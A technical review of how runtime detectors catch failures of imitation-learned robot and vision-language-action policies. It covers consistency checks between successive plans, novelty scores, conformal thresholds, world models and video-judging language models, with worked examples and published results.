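Since a bare cloned policy gives no sign of trouble, another component has to detect its failures. The gaps in the policy's training, and the failures of cars and robot arms, lead to seven requirements for that component:

| Requirement | Reason | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Track failures of this policy, not novelty | A policy can succeed in new conditions and fail in familiar ones | Compare scores for failures in familiar conditions with scores for successes in altered ones |
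| Give enough notice | In some Tesla crashes, the alert came only just before the impact | Compare the time between alarm and harm with the time the response takes |
| Cover unlisted failures | Demonstrations contain few failures, and nobody can list them all in advance | Leave one kind of failure out of development, then count how many of that kind the detector catches |
| Avoid the policy's blind spots | A policy that follows the wrong cue can be confident and move smoothly | Test on failures in which the policy was confident |
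| Identify what is going wrong | An arm holding the wrong object needs a different correction from one holding nothing | Compare the diagnosis with people's labels, giving each kind of failure equal weight |
| Run in real time | The robot keeps moving while the detector calculates | Time the whole calculation on the robot's own computer |
| Lead to a safe response | An alarm that nobody notices prevents nothing | Measure damage and completed tasks with the response in operation |

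Some of these requirements conflict. For example, a detector can catch failures that nobody listed in advance by flagging anything unusual, but then it will also flag unfamiliar situations that are harmless.

### Failure rather than novelty

Agia tested a policy that controlled two simulated robots closing a box. When he changed the size of the box, the policy still succeeded in 41% of rollouts. One detector measured how far the policy's internal summary of the camera images was from those in earlier successful rollouts. It caught every failure but also raised an alarm on every success, so it had detected only that the box was different. Another detector, STAC, checks whether the policy's successive plans agree with one another. It caught 99% of the failures and raised no alarm on 93% of the successes.

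A novelty score can even be lower for failed rollouts than for successful ones. Lee and Har measured how far π0.5's internal values were from those in successful runs. This score had an AUROC of 0.948 on LIBERO-Spatial with altered backgrounds, but only 0.362 on LIBERO-10 with altered objects, where the failed rollout had the lower score in almost two-thirds of pairs of failed and successful rollouts. A developer who tested only on LIBERO-Spatial would have thought the detector was excellent.

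### How much notice a response needs

In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran simulations with a VLA that produces actions in chunks of 8 and carries out 20 actions a second, so each chunk lasts 0.4 seconds.

If a person needs 5 seconds to look up, understand the scene and take over, and each chunk lasts 0.4 seconds, the robot executes 12.5 chunks in that time. The alarm therefore has to come about 13 chunks before the harm. An alarm after failure onset may be soon enough if the gripper is empty, but not if a cup is falling.

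The detector's own calculation uses up part of the notice. The one that Podolinsky and colleagues built is a small network that reads the VLA's internal values. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, built a slower one that learns what observations look like in successful runs, and also timed STAC, using 256 sampled plans at every step. Agia used GPT-4o, a general-purpose AI model, to judge videos of the robot. These are the delays, measured on different computers:

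| Delay | Seconds | Chunks of 0.4 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Detector of Podolinsky and colleagues | 0.00012 | 0.0003 |
| Detector of Xu and colleagues | 0.04 | 0.1 |
| STAC with 256 samples | 1.45 | 3.6 |
| Person taking over (example) | 5 | 12.5 |
| GPT-4o judging a video | 14 | 35 |

STAC can run much faster with fewer samples, but its comparison between plans becomes less reliable. Podolinsky and colleagues used 10 samples, which took about 0.02 seconds.

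People's response times vary far more than a single figure of 5 seconds suggests. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews research on drivers who take over from an automated car. In one analysis it cites, covering 520 takeover cases, the average time was 2.72 seconds, but averages for individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Some drivers take much longer than the average, so a system that allows only the average time will not give them long enough. These times also end at the driver's first deliberate movement of the wheel or brake, so they exclude the time needed to avoid a hazard.

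Some production cars give far less notice than this. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests of two cars in situations they could not handle. On average, the takeover request came 0.56 seconds before the car left its lane in one case and 0.47 seconds before in the other.

A warning can come too early. Liang and colleagues found that takeovers go worse when drivers have more time than they need, and that drivers may mistake an early request for a false alarm.

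In a short task, a person may react too slowly to prevent a failure, however good the detector is. When Podolinsky and colleagues tested a real arm, missed grasps became apparent an average of 4.7 seconds into the rollout. Someone who needs 5 seconds to react could not prevent the average missed grasp even if the alarm sounded as the arm started to move. The robot would have to pause by itself while the person decides what to do, which is possible for most arms but not for a car at speed.

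### Failures nobody listed

Even a simple task can go wrong in many ways. Xu and colleagues trained one policy to put a square nut on a peg in simulation. In some rollouts the arm never picked up the nut, in some the nut slipped out early or late, and in others it ended up on the peg at various wrong angles. They concluded that failures may be too diverse to list, so they built their detector from successful runs alone.

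A list of failure types made in one setting may also fit another badly. Podolinsky and colleagues sorted failures into ten kinds, including "other". For the VLA GR00T N1.7, 37% of failures on a large simulated benchmark involved the wrong object, compared with 1% on a real arm with eight different tasks. Missed grasps made up 9% of failures in simulation and 57% on the real arm. A detector trained mainly on the simulated failures would have had relatively few examples of missed grasps, the most common failure on the real arm.

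A test of the diagnosis should give each kind of failure equal weight, because a component that always reported a missed grasp would be correct for 57% of the real arm's failures without diagnosing anything.

### Blind spots shared with the policy

A detector that reads the policy's internal values can't recover information that the policy's image-processing network has discarded. If a glass cup barely affects those values, the policy may fail to grasp it and the detector may miss the failure.

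A detector can also learn the same shortcut as the policy. Xu and colleagues found that their learned scores sometimes depended more on simple readings, such as whether the gripper was open or closed, than on the camera images. A policy that lifts whenever its gripper is closed likewise ignores camera evidence of a missed grasp.

Checking the policy's actions has a similar weakness when the policy is consistently wrong. STAC, which checks whether successive plans agree, caught only 44% of failures in simulated tests where the robot mostly stalled or drifted steadily off course, because the plans still agreed.

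A separately trained model avoids some of these problems, but sun glare can blind it too if it uses the same cameras as the policy. A large separate model can also be slow; GPT-4o took 14 seconds.

### Why most alarms can be false

Precision, the share of alarms that are real, falls as failures become rarer, so even a good detector can be wrong most times it sounds. Podolinsky and colleagues use Bayes' rule to calculate it:

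share of real alarms = pD / (pD + (1 − p)F)

Here p is the share of rollouts that fail, D is the detection rate and F is the false-alarm rate. Suppose 2% of rollouts fail, the detection rate is 90% and the false-alarm rate is 5%. In 1,000 rollouts:

- 20 fail, and the alarm sounds on 18 of them.
- 980 succeed, and the alarm sounds on 49 of them.

That makes 67 alarms, of which 18, or about 27%, are real. Catching all 20 failures would raise the share to only 29%. To make half the alarms real, the developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 1.8%.

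In one test, Podolinsky and colleagues aimed for a false-alarm rate of at most 20% and a detection rate of at least 35%, counting only alarms raised by the time the failure began. If the detector meets both targets, at least 71% of its alarms are real, but only because about 58% of the rollouts failed. If 2% had failed, meeting the same targets would guarantee only that about 3% of the alarms were real.

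The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how disruptive each one is. A half-second pause is a minor nuisance, but a person called across a factory 49 times for nothing may start to ignore the alarm.

### Setting a threshold from successful runs

Researchers often control false alarms with conformal prediction, a way to set a threshold from past runs so that a chosen error rate is not exceeded on similar new runs. Lee and Har used it as follows:

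1. They collected 50 successful rollouts for calibration, separate from any used to build the detectors.
2. They recorded the highest score in each rollout.
3. They sorted the 50 values from lowest to highest.
4. They set the threshold at the 49th value, so the alarm sounds whenever a score exceeds it.

The method uses each rollout's highest score because a detector makes many checks during a rollout. If every check had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, a successful rollout with 100 checks would have a 99% chance of at least one false alarm.

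The position in the sorted list comes from this formula:

k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

N is the number of calibration runs, α is the highest acceptable false-alarm rate, and the brackets mean "round up". With N = 50 and α = 5%, 51 × 0.95 = 48.45, which rounds up to 49.

This works because, if the next rollout also succeeds under the same conditions as the 50 calibration runs, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. It causes a false alarm only if that score lands in one of the top two places, above the 49th calibration value, which has a chance of 2/51, or 3.9%. A threshold at the 48th value would raise the chance to 3/51, or 5.9%, which is over the target.

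This reasoning doesn't depend on how the detector calculates its scores, but it requires enough successful runs. Limiting false alarms to a 5% rate takes at least 19. Agia had only 10 for the real robot, so even a threshold set at the highest score from those runs only limits the false-alarm rate to 1/11, or about 9%.

The limit also holds only on average across possible sets of calibration runs, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold that is too low. Podolinsky and colleagues calibrated a detector in this way 14 times with a 10% target. On familiar tasks, the false-alarm rate averaged 9.3%, but 6 detectors exceeded 10%. Some of that variation probably comes from the small number of test rollouts.

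If a robot has two detectors, each with a 5% limit on false alarms, and stops when either raises an alarm, the combined false-alarm rate could reach 10%. Römer and colleagues' detector instead raises an alarm only when its observation score and action score are both too high. This keeps the combined rate within 5%, but the detector misses any failure that makes only one score too high.

### Thresholds that change during the task

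Scores often vary during a normal rollout. They may be low while the arm crosses an empty table and higher while it lines up a grasp. A fixed threshold has to allow for the highest normal scores, so it can miss a lower score that is still too high for an easy part of the task.

A time-varying threshold follows the normal pattern. Xu and colleagues calculate it by splitting the successful runs into two groups. The first group gives the average score at each moment, along with a measure of how much scores normally vary then. For each run in the other group, they find the largest amount by which its score departs from that average, measured in units of the normal variation. Conformal prediction then selects a multiplier large enough to cover most of these departures, and the threshold at each moment is:

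threshold = average score + multiplier × normal variation

With a multiplier of 2, the thresholds for the cup task might look like this:

| Time | Usual activity | Average score | Normal variation | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second 2 | Reaching | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Second 8 | Grasping | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| Second 12 | Carrying | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |

A score of 3 at second 2 sets off the alarm, even though it would fall below a fixed threshold of 6. *FailureSpot* (2026), a more recent detector for VLAs, uses the same kind of threshold.

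A time-varying threshold can trigger alarms much earlier than a fixed one. STAC's score adds up over the rollout, so a fixed threshold has to be near the total for a complete successful run. When Xu and colleagues tested STAC with a fixed threshold on the nut-and-peg task, the average alarm came at step 352, although the average successful rollout had finished by step 151. With a time-varying threshold, the average alarm came at step 119. On a can-moving task, alarms also came earlier, but a weighted average of the detection rate and the share of successes without an alarm fell from 0.31 to 0.22.

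A time-varying threshold assumes that the robot works at its usual pace. Suppose the arm in the example moves at two-thirds of its normal speed and reaches the cup at second 12. Its score of 4 is normal for a grasp, but the threshold has already dropped to 2, so a successful rollout sets off the alarm. The alarm can also miss a failure at second 8, when the slow arm is still reaching. A score of 5 would be a clear sign of trouble at that stage, but it is below the threshold of 6.

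Xu and colleagues encountered false alarms of this kind on real robots folding towels and cleaning up spills. They set thresholds using runs in familiar conditions. When they then crumpled the towel or changed its colour, some detectors raised an alarm on every rollout, including the successful ones. The successful rollouts were often slower and jerkier than usual, and Xu and colleagues suggest that some should perhaps count as failures. Setting separate thresholds for each condition worked better but required successful runs in every new condition.

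Lee and Har kept a fixed threshold because altered conditions can change how fast the robot works, so a given moment in a new rollout may not match the same moment in the calibration runs.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Both kinds of threshold limit false alarms on successful runs like those used for calibration, but neither guarantees how many failures the detector will catch. A detector that scored every rollout at random would meet the same 5% limit, and with the 49th of 50 values as its threshold, it would catch only about 4% of failures.

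Agia notes that a guarantee about catching failures would require calibration on failed runs as well as successful ones. Podolinsky and colleagues use failed runs to set targets for both missed failures and false alarms. But failed runs are harder to collect, and a guarantee based on them would cover only failures similar to those collected.

The limit on false alarms can also fail when conditions change. With a 20% target, Podolinsky and colleagues measured these average false-alarm rates for one detector:

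| Threshold | Familiar tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 19% | 37% |
| Time-varying | 18% | 31% |

Including altered conditions in the calibration runs can reduce this problem. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) ran policies with extra objects in the scene and reworded instructions, then used these rollouts to train and calibrate a detector. They measured its performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines detection rate and precision. Averaged over nine threshold settings, F1 rose from 0.41 to 0.54 for π0 on a real arm, and from 0.75 to 0.81 for π0-FAST.

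The improvement for π0 is less impressive than it looks, because more than half of the rollouts failed and a detector that always raised an alarm would have scored 0.73. For π0-FAST, the same rule would have scored 0.77, slightly below the new detector. The approach also depends on developers choosing alterations that resemble the conditions the robot will face.

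## Detecting unfamiliar observations

One kind of failure detector requires no recordings of failures. It measures how much the robot's current observation differs from those in demonstrations or successful rollouts, and raises an alarm when the difference is too large. Dean Pomerleau tried this in the early 1990s on ALVINN, a neural network that steered a van.

### ALVINN's redrawn road

Pomerleau, in *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation* (1992), estimated how far to trust ALVINN's steering by having the network redraw the camera image as well.

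The original network passed 960 pixels (30 by 32) through a much smaller layer of hidden units, whose values determined the steering. Pomerleau added 960 outputs, one for each pixel, and trained the network to copy the driver's steering and reproduce the image at the same time. Training took about three minutes, during which a person drove a quarter to half a mile.

The redrawn image has to pass through the small hidden layer. That layer has room for features that recur in the training images, such as road edges and lane markings, but not for every detail of an arbitrary picture. A familiar road therefore comes out well and an unfamiliar one comes out distorted. Pomerleau measured the match with a correlation:

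ρ(I, R) = (mean of I·R − mean of I × mean of R) / (σ_I × σ_R)

I stands for the pixel values of the camera image and R for those of the redrawn one. I·R is their pixel-by-pixel product, and each σ is a standard deviation, which measures how much the values vary within an image. The reconstruction error is 1 − ρ.

Suppose an image has four pixels with values 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8. A redrawn version with values 0.4, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.7 has less contrast but the same pattern, so ρ is 1 and the error is 0. A version with values 0.2, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.8 does not match the original pattern, so ρ is 0 and the error is 1. Pomerleau chose correlation because the brightness and contrast of a redrawn image can be wrong even when the scene is familiar.

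He tested the method on a quarter mile of road that began as a single-lane path and widened into a two-lane street. The network had not been trained on the fork in between or on the two-lane street. Its steering error, measured against a person's steering, had a correlation of 0.92 with its reconstruction error. But this was one drive, and the unfamiliar stretch was also where the network steered badly, so the result doesn't show how reconstruction error would respond to a harmless change, such as fresh paint on a familiar lane.

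Pomerleau used the score in several ways:

- The van drove faster when the redrawn image was accurate and slower when it was poor.
- A sharp rise in error near an intersection marked on a rough map showed that the van had reached it, which corrected its estimated position.
- Several networks, each trained on a different type of road, ran side by side, and the one with the lowest error steered. With this arrangement the van drove on one-, two- and four-lane roads at up to 30 miles an hour.

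He attributed the method's success to the small number of hidden units and the narrow range of training situations, which together kept the network from learning to redraw arbitrary images. He worried mainly that redrawing would force the hidden units to encode details irrelevant to steering, but he saw no sign of this in his tests. With a larger network, the error may stay low even on unfamiliar images because the network can redraw them well too.

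### Random network distillation

Instead of the image itself, a network can learn to reproduce a list of arbitrary numbers calculated from the image. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, designed this method to reward game-playing programs for reaching new places. Robotics researchers use the same score as an alarm:

1. An engineer creates a "target" network with random weights and never changes them. It turns each observation into a list of numbers with no particular meaning.
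2. A second network, the "predictor", trains on familiar observations to produce the same lists.
3. At run time, both networks process the new observation, and the score is the squared difference between their outputs.

score = ‖predictor(x) − target(x)‖²

For an ordinary cup, the target might output (0.3, −1.2) and the predictor (0.4, −1.1), which gives a score of 0.02. For an unusually wide cup, they might output (0.9, 0.5) and (0.1, −0.3), which gives 1.28.

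Burda and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. They trained predictors on zeros mixed with different amounts of a second digit, then measured the error on new images of the second digit. The error fell as the training data included more examples of that digit.

The random target keeps aleatoric uncertainty from raising the prediction error. If the predictor had to forecast the demonstrator's next movement instead, it would make large errors at the box that people pass on either side, even after thousands of demonstrations. The target network always gives the same output for the same observation, so the predictor can learn that output wherever it has enough data. In theory the predictor could learn to match the target on every input, which would make the score useless, but ordinary training did not do this in the digit test.

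Xu and colleagues feed the two networks the robot's planned actions as well as its observation, while in their runtime detector Römer and colleagues feed them only the policy's summary of the observation.

### A density score from flow matching

Xu and colleagues also introduced a score called logpZO. It uses flow matching, which some policies use to turn noise into movements, but in reverse, to turn observations into noise. An observation here is a list of numbers combining image features and the robot's joint positions.

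1. During training, a program pairs each familiar observation O with a random noise sample Z and picks points on the straight line between them. The network f learns to predict the direction of travel, Z − O, from each point.
2. At run time, the network takes one full step from the new observation: Z′ = O + f(O, 0). The 0 marks the start of the line.
3. The score is the squared length of the result, ‖Z′‖².

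Xu and colleagues treat Z′ as a noise sample. Noise drawn from a bell curve is rarely far from zero, so a large Z′ is improbable and suggests that the observation is unfamiliar.

Using a single step also makes the score closely related to Pomerleau's. At the start of the line, the network receives O but has no information about the noise sample Z. Since the noise averages zero, predicting −O minimises the expected squared error. A perfectly trained network would therefore give Z′ = 0 for every familiar observation, so the score measures how badly the network reproduces its input with the sign reversed.

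For example, for a familiar observation of (0.6, −0.2), the network might output (−0.55, 0.25). The two sum to (0.05, 0.05), which gives a score of 0.005. For an unfamiliar observation of (2.0, 1.0), it might output (−0.7, −0.3). These sum to (1.3, 0.7), which gives a score of 2.18.

### How well the scores catch failures

Xu and colleagues built these scores into FAIL-Detect, a system that applies a time-varying conformal threshold to whichever score the engineer chooses. They compared nine scores, none of which needs failed rollouts. They used two existing methods as baselines: STAC, which compares successive plans, and a clustering method that measures the distance from the current image features to the nearest of 64 typical ones.

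The simulated tasks were putting a nut on a peg, moving a can between bins, passing a hammer between two arms and assembling a frame. In half of the test settings, the researchers raised the camera by 10 centimetres partway through, as if someone had knocked it.

With the best score in each setting, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the best score was identified after testing, while an engineer has to choose one beforehand. The most consistent score was logpZO, which ranked in the top three in 11 of 16 simulated comparisons. Random network distillation did so in 10, STAC in 9 and clustering in 3.

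The peg task could fail because the nut slipped, tilted or stayed on the table, and the alarm did not necessarily come before the failure. In one rollout, logpZO's score jumped as the nut left the gripper.

On the real robot, two arms had to fold a towel twice and push it to the corner of the table. The policy succeeded in 96% of 50 ordinary rollouts. In one test, a person pulled the towel out of place after the first fold, and logpZO's alarm sounded when the second fold failed. In another, the towel started crumpled with a spatula beside it, and the alarm sounded when the left arm failed to complete the first fold.

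Both alarms were correct. But the policy still folded the crumpled towel in 58% of 50 rollouts, so many false alarms were possible with thresholds set on flat towels.

### Filtering out harmless anomalies

The FIDeL system, described in *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering*, tries to remove such false alarms by adding a second check. It divides each camera image into patches and stores the average features of each patch at each moment of the demonstrations, along with how much they vary. It then works in three steps:

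1. FIDeL compares the current image with every stored moment and finds the closest match. A robot that is slower than usual is therefore still compared with the right stage of the task.
2. If too many patches differ from that moment by more than their conformal thresholds allow, FIDeL flags an anomaly.
3. A vision-language model receives the current image, a matching image from a demonstration, a map of the unusual patches and a written description of the task. It then decides whether the anomaly is harmless or a failure.

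The description can supply knowledge that the demonstrations lack, such as the shop's rule about cup handles.

The BotFails dataset, created to test FIDeL, covers six household tasks and four industrial ones, such as pouring coffee and sorting screws. It includes failures, such as a spilled cup, and harmless anomalies, such as a person walking past in the background. A person controlled the robot in these recordings, so the mistakes may differ from those a policy makes. FIDeL was therefore also tested on soldering by a cloned policy.

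The first test measured how well each score separated unusual images from normal ones, before any filtering. These are the AUROC values, calculated over individual images instead of whole rollouts:

| Score | BotFails | Soldering |
|---|---|---|
| FIDeL | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| logpZO | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Redrawing the image | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| STAC | Not applicable | 0.54 |

Redrawing the image, the method closest to Pomerleau's, did no better than guessing on BotFails. FIDeL's developers note that the networks used for redrawing often generalise well enough to redraw unusual images too.

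The second test counted only failures as correct alarms. As a result, the share of normal soldering images that FIDeL's unfiltered alarm passed fell by 23 percentage points. With the filter, FIDeL caught 85.8% of the images showing failures but still raised false alarms on 25.2% of the others. The filter also discarded a few real failures.

The vision-language model takes a lot of computation, so frequent anomalies would slow the system down. FIDeL can also miss mistakes that depend on order. If the robot has to press three buttons in sequence but presses them in the wrong order, every image may look like one from the demonstrations.

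### Checking whether the scene follows from the action

When an object slips from the gripper, each image may still look familiar on its own. Suppose the robot commands a lift and the cup stays on the table. The demonstrations contain images of a cup on the table and of a raised gripper, but no sequence in which the gripper rises and leaves the cup behind.

Huang and colleagues built their surgical failure detector to catch this kind of mismatch, using a world model trained only on successful demonstrations. The model receives four recent observations and the next four commanded actions, then evaluates the image that followed. Like logpZO, it runs flow matching backwards to turn that image into noise, but the result also depends on the earlier observations and the commands. A large result means the new image is an unlikely consequence of those commands.

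The tests covered picking up a needle and placing a ring over a post in simulation, and pulling back artificial tissue and inserting a small tube on a real surgical robot. With the camera on the robot's wrist, the detection rates were:

| Detector | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| World model | 95.6% | 2.5% |
| World model without the commands | 83.4% | 3.8% |
| logpZO | 61.9% | 2.5% |
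| Random network distillation | 42.2% | 2.5% |

The commands helped, but much of the advantage remained without them, so observing a short sequence was itself useful. Over four training runs, the full model averaged a detection rate of 93.4% and a false-alarm rate of 4.7%.

The detectors differed most on failures in which each image looked ordinary. When the needle slipped in the gripper, the world model caught all 20 cases, logpZO caught 4 and random network distillation caught none. When the camera froze during tube insertion, the world model caught 9 of 10 cases, logpZO caught 1 and random network distillation caught none. A frozen camera repeats an image that may be familiar, but the commanded movement should have changed the image. Huang and colleagues point out that a simple dedicated check could also catch a frozen camera.

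The world model has the opposite weakness: it often misses failures when a scene is strange from the start. With a fixed camera, it caught only 3 of 20 needle-pickup failures caused by an unusual starting position, while logpZO caught 19. The earlier images were already abnormal, and the later ones followed from them as expected. Sounding the alarm when either score was too high raised the overall detection rate for the fixed camera from 46.2% to 64.1%, with no false alarms in 80 successful rollouts.

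The detector scored 95.6% with the wrist camera but 46.2% with the fixed camera. It uses only eight time steps at a time. A robot that smoothly picks up the wrong needle may produce exactly the images that its commands should produce, so the detector could miss the error. The demonstrations came from a single operator, and the detector has not been tested on real tissue.

### Unfamiliar but succeeding, familiar but failing

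An unusual observation may be harmless and a familiar one may come before a failure, as *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) notes. Both situations were common for the flow-matching policy that Xu and colleagues tested in simulation:

| Task | Success with the usual camera position | Success after the camera moved |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a can | 98% | 84% |
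| Passing a hammer | 85% | 63% |
| Assembling a frame | 77% | 53% |

In the usual setting, the policy failed to assemble the frame in 23% of rollouts. After the camera moved, it still succeeded in more than half of rollouts, and an alarm triggered by the changed view would have been false in each of those successes.

A failure that begins in a familiar scene often becomes detectable later. Nearly all demonstrations succeed, so a nut dropped where no demonstrator dropped one looks unfamiliar. The detector therefore raises an alarm after the mistake, and may raise none if the failed scene resembles a successful one. For example, an empty gripper closed beside a cup can look much like a gripper about to grasp it.

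False alarms on successful rollouts are a bigger problem for policies meant to handle new tasks than for single-task policies. Suppose a factory robot does one job, meets unfamiliar conditions in 5 of 100 rollouts, and would complete 2 of those 5. An alarm that goes off whenever something is unfamiliar would interrupt those 2. If a household robot has an unfamiliar task in 80 of 100 rollouts and would complete 36 of those 80, the same alarm would interrupt all 36. The robot would never finish a new task without help, although the reason to use a general-purpose policy is that it can do new tasks.

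A vision-language-action (VLA) policy may have been trained on recordings from many laboratories, while its detector has data from only a few tasks. The detector can then flag an object as unfamiliar even though it was common in the policy's training data.

*SAFE* calls it "overly restrictive" to treat every unseen scenario as a failure. Its tests trained both scores on some tasks and applied them to others, with these AUROC results:

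| Policy and benchmark | Random network distillation, seen tasks | Random network distillation, unseen tasks | logpZO, seen tasks | logpZO, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Reproduction of π0, SimplerEnv | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.75 |

Both scores did worse on unseen tasks for every policy, though they remained well above chance for π0-FAST. Novelty can still be a good warning when most changes cause failures. *Act, Think or Abstain* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.81 for logpZO on LIBERO-PRO, where policies rarely succeed once the objects have moved.

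Römer and colleagues measured how often failure detectors for general-purpose policies raise false alarms. Their tests included real scenes with harmless additions, such as fruit or a pan. Overall, logpZO gave false alarms on 42% of successful rollouts and random network distillation on 46%, even though both had trained on the same data as the policies. A score based on disagreement between two copies of the policy gave false alarms on 19%. This score rises when the two copies would act differently, so a pan in the background has little effect if both still reach for the same bowl.

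Setting a separate threshold for each new condition can't prevent these false alarms the first time a robot attempts a task, because it has no successful rollouts to set the threshold from.

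## Detecting inconsistent actions and stalled progress

Other detectors examine the planned movement rather than how unfamiliar an observation is. They change something that shouldn't affect the movement and measure how much the movement changes.

Suppose a cup stands where it stood in many demonstrations. Two networks trained on those demonstrations should reach for the same spot, and a plan made now should match one made half a second later. The movements are more likely to differ if the cup stands somewhere the demonstrations barely cover. Researchers have tried several versions of this test:

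| Method | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | The trained network | The observation |
| Dropout | Which parts of the network are switched off | The observation and the trained weights |
| Weight perturbation | The weights, by small random amounts | The observation and the sampling noise |
| Repeated sampling | The sampling noise | The observation and the weights |
| Plan comparison | The moment of planning | The future steps that the plans cover |

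### Ensembles and dropout in driving

An ensemble is a set of networks trained on the same data, usually from different random starting weights. Training several networks takes a lot of computation, so *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal, 2018) used one network with dropout. Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step, so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Engineers normally turn it off after training, but Michelmore and colleagues left it on, so the same camera image could produce a different steering angle on each pass.

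The researchers used 24,496 images from a driving simulator and divided the steering range into 200 angles. For each image, the network made 128 predictions. They then calculated epistemic uncertainty with the formula given earlier, treating each prediction as if it came from a separate network. In preliminary results, this measure changed significantly up to five seconds before a crash. The simulated car drove at about 15 miles an hour, so it travelled about 33 metres in five seconds.

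Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, used an ensemble to choose a path as well as to detect trouble. Each network scores how likely a human expert would be to drive a given path, and the disagreement is the variance of those scores:

u(path) = variance across networks of log q(path | scene)

Suppose a car reaches a junction unlike any in its training data, and three networks give these scores, where higher is better:

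| Path | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Lowest score | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on | −1 | −9 | −8 | −9 | 12.7 |
| Sharp left | −8 | −1 | −9 | −9 | 12.7 |
| Gentle right | −3 | −3 | −2 | −3 | 0.2 |

A car with only network 1 would drive straight on. Filos and colleagues' method chooses the path whose lowest score is highest, here the gentle right. If the networks disagree too much about every path, a variant of the system prompts the human driver for a decision and learns from it. On recorded drives in Boston, the cautious paths were on average about 10% closer to the human's path than those of an earlier single-network method.

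Filos and colleagues say only that their method can detect and recover from some unfamiliar situations. If all three networks scored a dangerous path highly, its lowest score would be high and the variance between its scores low, so the car would take that path without an alarm.

### Comparing each plan with the next

A policy that produces action chunks already plans some steps more than once. If it plans steps 1 to 16 and the robot carries out the first 8, the next chunk covers steps 9 to 24, so both chunks include steps 9 to 16. In *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) built STAC to compare these overlapping parts. STAC is half of a system called Sentinel.

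Comparing one old plan with one new plan would cause false alarms, because a generative policy may sample a route to the left of a box one moment and to the right the next. STAC therefore samples a batch of plans each time, 32 or 256 depending on the task, and compares the batches. One of its distance measures is:

D = S(old, old) + S(new, new) − 2 × S(old, new)

S is the average similarity between plans drawn from the two batches named in the brackets. The similarity is 1 for identical plans and close to 0 for very different ones. For an arm approaching the box, D works out as follows:

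| Old batch | New batch | D |
|---|---|---|
| Half left, half right | Half left, half right | 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0 |
| Half left, half right | All left | 0.5 + 1 − 1 = 0.5 |
| All left | All right | 1 + 1 − 0 = 2 |

D is largest when the arm switches sides in front of the box, which could cause a collision. But D also rises to 0.5 when the arm merely settles on one of two good routes.

STAC adds up D over the rollout and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold set from successful runs. This helps catch slight but persistent jitter. But the total also grows with time, and Römer and colleagues found in 2025 that running totals detect failures mainly because failed rollouts last longer. On PushT, the block-pushing task, Agia and colleagues report a balanced accuracy above 90% for STAC. Römer and colleagues measured 71% on the same data, with settings chosen to reward early alarms.

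Suppose a cup slips out of the gripper just after the policy has planned to carry it to the shelf. If the policy responds to the next image by lowering the arm, the new plan contradicts the old one and D rises sharply. If the policy relies on the closed gripper and ignores the image, it continues towards the shelf and D stays low. STAC can therefore give a higher score to a policy recovering from a slip than to one continuing with an empty gripper.

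This weakness was serious in a simulated task where two robots had to cover a white box with a black blanket. When Agia and colleagues moved the box outside the range of the demonstrations, the policy succeeded in only 3% of rollouts. It often put the blanket in the wrong place while acting consistently, and STAC caught 12% of the failures.

### Judging progress from video

Sentinel's second component is a vision-language model that judges whether the robot is making progress. It receives a video of the rollout so far, at about one image a second, and a text prompt that describes the task, the time elapsed and the time limit. Following the prompt, the model writes its own questions about how the robot and objects have moved, answers them, and concludes with "ok" or "failure". Agia and colleagues found that the model's descriptions were more accurate when it wrote its own questions than when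 it used a fixed list.

The time limit matters because a slow robot and a stuck one can look alike for several seconds. The video matters too, because GPT-4o could not determine from a single image whether the lids had closed in the box-closing task. With one image, it raised a false alarm on every successful rollout. With video, its false-alarm rate was 9%.

The two halves of Sentinel work independently, and the robot stops if either raises an alarm. Agia and colleagues tested them on changes that mostly led to steady, consistent failures:

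| Detector | Blanket: detection rate | Blanket: false-alarm rate | Box closing: detection rate | Box closing: false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | 12% | 7% | 65% | 3% |
| Video check | 85% | 7% | 88% | 11% |
| Both | 88% | 11% | 96% | 14% |

Across the two tasks, the combination caught 93% of failures. The video check used a different model for each task, which makes the result look better than it would with a single model. GPT-4o worked well on box closing but raised false alarms on 95% of successful blanket rollouts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked well on the blanket task, especially with several prompts combined, but raised false alarms on 65% of successful box closings. A developer would have to test the candidate models on each new task before relying on one. These were leading models in 2024, and Agia and colleagues expected later ones to perform better and more consistently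 across tasks.

Sentinel also performed well on a real robot pushing a chair under a table. There were 20 rollouts, of which 10 failed. STAC detected 8 of the failures and the video check detected 9. Together they detected all 10, with one false alarm, though 20 rollouts are too few to estimate the detection or false-alarm rate precisely.

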